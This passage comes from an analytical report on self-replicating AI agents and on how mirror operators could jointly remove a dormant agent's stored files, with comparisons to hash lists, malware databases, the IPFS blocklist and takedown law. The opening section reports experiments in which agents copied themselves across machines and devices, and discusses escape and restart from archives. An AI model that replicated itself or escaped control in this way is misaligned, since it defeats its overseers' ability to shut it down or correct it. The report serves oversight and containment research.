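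In a few runs the agents did this last step too. In one, an agent using Qwen3.6-27B received a single prompt and spread to three more machines, with each copy starting the next. The machines were on three continents, and the sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the run.

The targets were deliberately easy, and the agents knew where to find them. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 GB through a company's network for each new copy would be very noticeable. Air and colleagues reply in effect that large transfers are normal wherever people work with AI models. O'Reilly is probably right about most office networks, but few office computers could run these models, and the machines that can are often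 in places where a 100 GB transfer looks ordinary.

Anthropic examined much cheaper hardware in a report of 12 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model on all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. No other downloadable model in the test could complete the process without GLM-5.2's help. Anthropic called the result an upper bound because it had left the devices unprotected.

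In another experiment, Anthropic ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap television boxes. Such a network would have no central off switch. The model produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 500-token reply would take more than 20 minutes. Anthropic still expected that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

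Starting a copy is easier than keeping it running. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in 2025 that models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies on it and maintain access. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, even as models became much better at the tasks involved.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, calls the evidence for autonomous replication speculative. It bases this on two conflicting studies from 2025 and doesn't take account of Air and colleagues' results. But its main objection still applies. Neither study showed an agent replicating over a long period without human help while dealing with realistic obstacles, and a chain that ran for less than three hours in a prepared network doesn't show that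 either.

### Whether anyone would notice a return

AI agents have broken into other systems and broken out of their own. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) separates both from a full escape, which he calls hypothetical but "perhaps nearby". A dormant agent that returned from an archive and kept itself running would be a form of escape, and there is no public record of one.

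The significance of this absence depends on who would have restarted the agent. An agent that restarted without human help would need somebody else's computer or money, and the owner might eventually notice the loss. A person who restarted an old agent at home from a saved folder would leave almost no public trace. The agent would look like any other, and even its provider might not know that a host had once deleted its files.

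## Whether mirror operators could remove material together

Anyone who wants an agent's stored files removed has to find each operator that holds a copy and ask it separately. A joint system would send one notice to all of them and collect their answers. No public system is known to do this for agents' files, but existing systems for child abuse images, malicious packages and the file-sharing network IPFS each do part of this.

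### Who would send the notice, and what it would contain

Operators need a reason to act on a removal notice. For leaked source code, the reason is usually that the sender owns the copyright, but an agent's notes may have no copyright owner. The company that ran the agent knows most about what the agent wrote, but it might also want to remove evidence of its own mistakes. An independent body that first checked the company's account would be a safer sender. It could not compel operators to act, so they would have to agree in advance to consider its notices.

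The notice would list the addresses of known copies and more than one hash for each file, because hosts use different hash functions. Someone who has the files must compute each hash, because nobody can convert one kind into another. Google's Go cache has a single hash for a whole package, so its staff would need the package's name and version.

The sender also has to leave out files that other people use. An agent's repository may well contain a common licence or an open-source library, and the hashes of those files would match a huge number of unrelated repositories. Anthropic's notice of March 2026 led GitHub to disable about 8,100 repositories, and a joint notice could repeat a similar mistake on every site at once. Listing individual files is much safer than listing repositories or fork networks.

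Each operator would then hide any matching files, check them and decide what to do, much as Software Heritage asks its mirrors to do now. It would also report whether it had erased the files, hidden them, refused or found nothing. Otherwise, the sender couldn't tell whether the operator had acted. Bae and Yagemann suggest a related tool for packages, a public signal showing whether a package's source is still online and when someone last checked. An operator that had never received a notice could use this signal to find copies whose source had disappeared.

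### An invented case, from discovery to confirmation

Suppose a security researcher finds a public GitHub repository where a company's agent saved its work before the company stopped it. Of the repository's 40 files, 28 belong to an unmodified open-source library, eight are notes, three are programs the agent wrote, and one contains two working passwords.

On Monday the researcher tells the company and GitHub. The company changes both passwords and closes the agent's account with its model provider. These steps come first because they don't depend on finding any copies.

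On Tuesday the company asks an independent clearing house (no such body exists) to send a notice. The clearing house's staff compare the files with the company's records to confirm that the agent produced them. They drop the 28 library files and compute hashes for the other 12.

GitHub searches for the 12 files and finds them in the original repository and four of its five forks. The owner of the fifth kept only the library, so GitHub leaves that fork alone. One of the other four belongs to a student who has added weeks of unrelated work, so GitHub gives the student a day to remove the files from the fork and its history. It disables the original repository and the other three forks. GitHub would need a new procedure for such a search.

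The clearing house also contacts seven other operators:

| Copy | Who can act | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A package in Google's Go cache | The Go team | It removes the package but keeps the hash |
| An import on GitCode | The account holder or GitCode | Neither replies |
| Software Heritage | Its staff | They hide the files, then delete them |
| Two mirrors of the archive | Each mirror's operator | One deletes the files and the other keeps them hidden |
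| Edited notes on Hugging Face | The uploader or Hugging Face | Hugging Face deletes them after a person finds them |
| Files at VirusTotal | VirusTotal | It withdraws the passwords and keeps the rest for subscribers |
| Private downloads and torrents | Whoever has the files | Nobody knows how many there are |

The hash search misses the notes on Hugging Face because someone added a date at the top. The researcher finds them by searching for an odd phrase the agent used, which is also how people traced OpenAI's agents to more websites.

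GitCode is harder to deal with. The company could send a formal letter and eventually go to court in Chongqing, but it would first need a legal claim to the notes. The clearing house can't reach people who downloaded the files or share them as torrents, since no operator controls their machines.

Two weeks later, the clearing house tries to open the files at every known address. Others should check too. *Blocklist Requirements & Governance*, an early working draft about IPFS, suggests letting any outsider test whether an operator blocks a few known files. In its final report on the invented case, the clearing house could honestly state only that seven of eight known operators had acted and that the number of private copies was unknown.

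### Hash lists for child abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps a list of hashes of child sexual abuse images and videos, which it shares with technology companies and law enforcement. According to the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, software creates a hash after a human assessor has examined an image and classified it as criminal.

The IWF's list had 3,224,085 hashes by the end of 2025, according to its *All-time hash data*. Assessors examined 514,831 images and videos that year and added 317,101 of them to the list. Only 54 members subscribed to it, though a single large company can apply it to a great many uploads. These figures don't show how many copies the members blocked.

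INHOPE is an association of national hotlines that share records of suspected child abuse material across borders. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists 57 hotlines in 52 countries, which identified and exchanged more than 4.7 million such records that year through a shared system. INHOPE's Irish hotline got 99.6% of the abuse material reported to it taken down, wherever it was hosted, according to RTÉ's *Sites hosting child abuse material using paywalls to evade detection*.

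That result is impressive, but it covers only reported material. The same hotline warns that more sites now use paywalls, which make content harder for the public to find and report.

Agreement about the content probably explains much of this success. Child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, so a hotline in Dublin rarely has to persuade a foreign host to remove them. An agent's notes are usually legal to possess, and their danger depends on what someone does with them. Operators would need much more explanation before removing them, and more would refuse.

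Exact matching misses altered copies here too. Changing a single pixel is enough to prevent a match, according to IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. An agent's notes are even more likely to change because the agent keeps adding to them while it works, so copies made a day apart may not match even if nobody is trying to avoid a blocklist.

Hugging Face could compare the chunks it already stores for large model files instead of comparing whole files. A model with a few renamed labels would still share most of its chunks with the original. This wouldn't catch a compressed version, whose numbers are different throughout, and it would help little with an agent's notes, which often fit in a single 64 KB chunk. Finding edited notes requires searching for distinctive phrases and having a person check the results.

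The IWF also offers its list to AI companies. IWF's *Generative AI Model Providers* recommends using it to keep known images out of uploads and training data. The list contains hashes of images and videos, so it can't identify a model trained to produce new ones.

### Public records of malicious packages

Package registries used to remove malware without telling one another much about it. ITPro's *OpenSSF malicious packages repository launches in bid to counter security threats* quotes the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, as saying removals "often occur without any public record". In October 2023 the group opened a shared database to provide that record. Brown and Harush Kadouri (2023) write that it started with more than 15,000 reports from OpenSSF's own analysis, the security company Checkmarx and GitHub.

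Anyone can submit a report to OpenSSF's database. *How to contribute* requires a review of every submission, including those from project members. Trusted researchers can also supply reports automatically, which makes the database much faster to update than the IWF's list.

Each malicious package gets an identifier, and other programs can search the database for a package by name, version and registry. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) describes a tool that checks each proposed change to a project and rejects any that would add a listed package. Douglas, who works for the software company Cloudsmith, advises developers to wait at least three days before installing a new release. He says most malicious packages are classified in the database within that time, but gives no data for this.

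Douglas also tested a scanner on a harmless package he had written and named "Reuests", after a known malicious imitation of the popular package Requests. The database lists every version under that name as malicious, whatever the files contain. Unlike matching by hash, matching by name catches a package whose author keeps changing the code, but it misses the same code under a new name and can flag a harmless file under a listed one. A notice about an agent's files should therefore include both hashes and addresses.

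The database warns people about packages but doesn't delete anything. A mirror operator could use it to find packages that the main registry has removed, which would make up for the missing removal notices that *IntelliRadar* described. Someone would still have to write software that checks the mirror against the database and hides the matches.

The registries also differ in what they leave behind. npm replaces removed malware with a placeholder, while PyPI may leave nothing. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined package names that AI models suggest to programmers and found at least 23 that had once been used for malware. Thirteen were npm placeholders and ten were missing from PyPI. The models keep suggesting such names after a removal, which gives attackers a reason to register them again.

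A placeholder keeps the name occupied and tells visitors what happened. Hosts could replace an agent's repository with an empty page and a short explanation, which would stop a stranger from reusing an address that other programs might still visit.

### The IPFS blocklist

The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) is the closest parallel to independent mirrors. It is a network where people store files on their own computers and share them with others. A file's address comes from its hash, so it doesn't depend on who stores the file. People without the necessary software can fetch files through websites called gateways.

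Protocol Labs, the largest contributor to the project, started a public blocklist in 2021. Anyone can email a request, and the company's moderators decide whether to add the file. Other gateway operators can choose to use the list.

Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Galaxy*, examined more than 400,000 blocklist entries. About 88% of the files were listed because of copyright claims. Over nearly three months, the moderators accepted more than 60% of the emails they received but did not block most of the individual files reported. Copyright agencies tended to send long, unverified lists, which suggests human review prevented a lot of unjustified blocking.

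Half of the files the moderators blocklisted were on the list within a day, but files had been available for an average of 713 days before they were listed. Most of the delay came before anyone complained, so a faster review would have made little difference. Joint removal of an agent's files would face the same problem. For example, OpenAI's agents left links public for about ten weeks.

Participation was poor outside Protocol Labs. In January 2024, Protocol Labs' own gateways blocked nearly all of the listed files in a daily sample, while those of large content delivery networks blocked only about 18%. The 18% figure is now out of date because Cloudflare, one of those networks, has announced that it is redirecting its public gateway's traffic to other gateways, including ipfs.io, which Protocol Labs managed at the time of the study.

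Even a gateway that blocks every file on the list doesn't remove those files from the computers that store them. Two computers offered more than 60% of the listed files, but removing those two might not make the files unavailable, because fewer than 0.1% of the listed files were on only one computer. Sokoto and colleagues also found that they could get around most gateways' filters, because one file can have several addresses.

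A list like this blocklist is hard to keep secret. Protocol Labs publishes a hash of each address instead of the address, so that people can't use the list as a directory of harmful files. But Sokoto and colleagues recovered 99.98% of the addresses by comparing the list with addresses they had seen in network traffic. A clearing house for agents' files would do better to send its list only to operators, and should still assume that it will leak.

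Some operators may also have ignored the blocklist because it gave no reasons for its entries. A gateway's owner might want to block phishing pages but not every academic book that draws a copyright complaint. Sokoto and colleagues recommend labelling each entry with a reason and keeping separate lists for different jurisdictions. They calculate that importing reports from anti-phishing services would more than triple the number of phishing files on the list and cut the average reaction time by 43%.

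*Blocklist Requirements & Governance* records similar complaints, including that nobody could tell how Protocol Labs compiled the list or how to appeal. It compares the risk to that of early blocklists of email servers, where a mistaken entry could stop a server from operating for weeks. The draft proposes that operators choose among several lists, make their own exceptions and get a warning if a list stops receiving updates. According to the IPFS documentation, visitors who request a blocked file get an error message but not the exact reason.

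These proposals would suit a joint removal system well. An operator that can reject one entry is more likely to accept the rest.

### What the law can require

The US Take It Down Act gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from a person who did not consent to its publication. It covers real photos and videos as well as deepfakes. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026 and warns of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

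According to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that the person believes it is nonconsensual, and contact details. Software Heritage asks for far more. If the platform does nothing, the person can complain to the FTC, according to National Law Review.

The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies within the same 48 hours. Under the FTC's guidance, people don't have to report the duplicates, whereas a copyright owner usually has to list every fork on GitHub. It is not yet clear what counts as a reasonable effort, but a platform that already stores hashes could hardly argue that searching for exact copies is too difficult.

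This duty applies to each platform separately. The FTC encourages but does not require companies to share hashes through StopNCII.org, or through a separate service for images of minors, so that other platforms can block the same image. A person whose image is on five sites may therefore need to send five requests.

The Act concerns intimate images published without consent, so it doesn't cover an agent's notes or a model that could produce such images. It could apply to a mirror that held them, but only if the mirror counted as a covered platform. The FTC's guidance mentions businesses that mainly provide a forum for users' content or that regularly publish such images. An automatic software mirror might not fit either description.

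The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to withdraw or recall it. The provider could close its own service and delete its pages on Hugging Face and ModelScope, but it couldn't delete copies re-uploaded under other people's accounts or stored on private machines. Someone who only mirrors a model would probably not count as its provider.

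The power to remove material would be much more effective against an agent that depends on a company's servers, because withdrawing the model would stop the agent, although its notes would remain.

Rules on tools for sexual deepfakes come closer to covering individual model files. Transformer reported in June 2026 that sharing nonconsensual sexual images was illegal in both the US and the UK, but that neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing the tools that make them. The UK had passed such a ban, but it had not yet taken effect. Whether re-uploading a model counts as distributing a tool will depend on the law's wording, though it would be odd to ban only the first upload.

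The EU was also moving towards a ban on "nudification" apps in mid-2026. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes how AI Forensics tested nine popular image-editing apps on the hub. Seven of them undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture when asked. AI Forensics then ran its own app, which collected requests without producing images. It received 1,081 submissions within a week, and 73% were sexual.

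A ban on apps would affect services like these, but it might not affect an adapter that people download and run at home unless the law also covered the files.

| Rule | Model files | An agent's notes | Mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | No | No | Only for intimate images, if the mirror is a covered platform |
| EU AI Act's withdrawal power | Yes, through the provider | No | Probably not directly |
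| UK law on deepfake tools | Probably, if made for this purpose | No | Possibly, if they distribute the tools |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Unclear | No | Unclear |

None of these rules would require an operator to remove a dormant agent's notes. Other laws might apply if the notes contained stolen data or someone's personal information. Otherwise, a joint removal would depend on the operators' own rules and willingness to cooperate.

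### Takedown requests against news mirrors

Governments and powerful people already use removal requests to suppress journalism, and a system that reached many operators at once would be very attractive to them. Qurium, a foundation that hosts independent media, documents 20 such requests (Qurium, 2025). Its Bifrost service makes live copies of blocked news sites and hosts them on large cloud platforms, such as Google's, because blocking a whole platform would do more damage than most censors would accept.

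Qurium found the requests in the Lumen Database, a public collection of legal complaints to technology companies. They dated from November 2021 to April 2025. Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator, sent five and demanded the removal of an entire site in four of them. A Venezuelan lawyer sent at least four, and a German reputation-management company sent one. In eight cases, the database withheld the sender's name.

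Twelve of the requests alleged defamation, but some articles received more than one kind of complaint. An article from the Azerbaijani site Azadliq drew a defamation claim in December 2023 and a copyright claim 12 days later. This looks like an attempt to find a legal ground that would work, although the second sender's identity isn't public.

Google did not remove any of the pages or sites from its search results, and it told Qurium about only one request. Qurium learned about the others later, in some cases years later. Because Qurium runs the mirrors, it is not a neutral judge of the complaints, but their dates and stated grounds come from a public record.

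Google's refusals are good evidence for letting each operator decide. If Google's decisions had automatically applied to every mirror, one careless reviewer could have removed an article everywhere. Independent checks make that less likely, but they also mean some justified removals will be incomplete.

Checking the sender's identity wouldn't be enough, because the requests from Roskomnadzor came from a real government agency. A joint system for agents' files should therefore limit what a notice can cover as well as who can send one. A reviewer who opened the files and found newspaper articles instead of an agent's notes and programs could reject the notice in a few minutes.

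The request from Pakistan is harder to classify. According to Qurium, a unit of the country's telecommunications regulator first made false claims about a report on the army chief's relatives. When that failed, the unit pointed out that the site had published passport copies with some personal details still visible. This second complaint had some merit, even if the sender's aim was to suppress the report. The right response was to redact the details and leave the article online, which an operator can do only if it has options besides deleting or refusing.

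The clearing house should also tell the affected account holders, unless this would interfere with an investigation, and publish its notices without the hashes and addresses, so that people know about removals and can appeal against them.

### Keeping evidence out of public view

Even a justified removal can destroy evidence. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) examines 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The registries no longer serve any of the 41 malicious releases in the study, so the researchers had to work out from advisories and later reports who published each release and when the registry removed it. They marked the values they inferred.

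Other researchers have filled such gaps with copies from mirrors that were slow to delete them, as *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* did. This is a poor way to preserve evidence because it depends on mirrors continuing to offer malware to everyone. If the operators together removed the material from every mirror, researchers would lose this source too, so the operators would need to keep a copy deliberately.

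Mirror operators could keep the files in restricted storage, hidden from the public but available to approved investigators. The Internet Watch Foundation already does something similar, letting safety companies create their own kinds of hashes from its images inside a secure environment. Researchers could likewise run their software on agents' files inside the store and take away only the results.

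Restricted storage has risks too. An employee might misuse the files, or an intruder might steal them. The risk grows if every operator keeps its own copy, as Software Heritage's tools encourage its mirrors to do when they delete something. As an invented example, suppose each store has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. With eight stores, the chance of at least one leak is about 15%. One or two well-protected copies would be safer than eight recovery copies with different rules.

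Erasure is the better choice for material that is harmful to keep and has little value as evidence. Working passwords are the clearest example, because investigators need to know that an agent had them but rarely need the passwords themselves. The same is true of most personal information about bystanders, which the researchers who published the pages from DseWiki removed first.

For an agent's notes and programs, restricted storage is a better default than erasure, because these files may be the only independent record of what the agent did. If the company that ran the agent also requested the removal, erasing every copy would leave outsiders to rely on that company's account. Keeping the files is also fairly safe, because nothing runs them while they are in a locked store. Operators should set a fixed date for deciding whether anyone still needs them.

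Withholding files rather than erasing them partly answers the objection that archives exist to preserve what other people delete. An archive could withhold an agent's files and still show their hashes and the date and reason for their removal. Someone who followed an old citation would learn what had been there and could ask for access. This is a loss for an archive that promises open access to everything it collects, but a much smaller one than erasure. The archive could also restore access if the removal notice turned out to be wrong.
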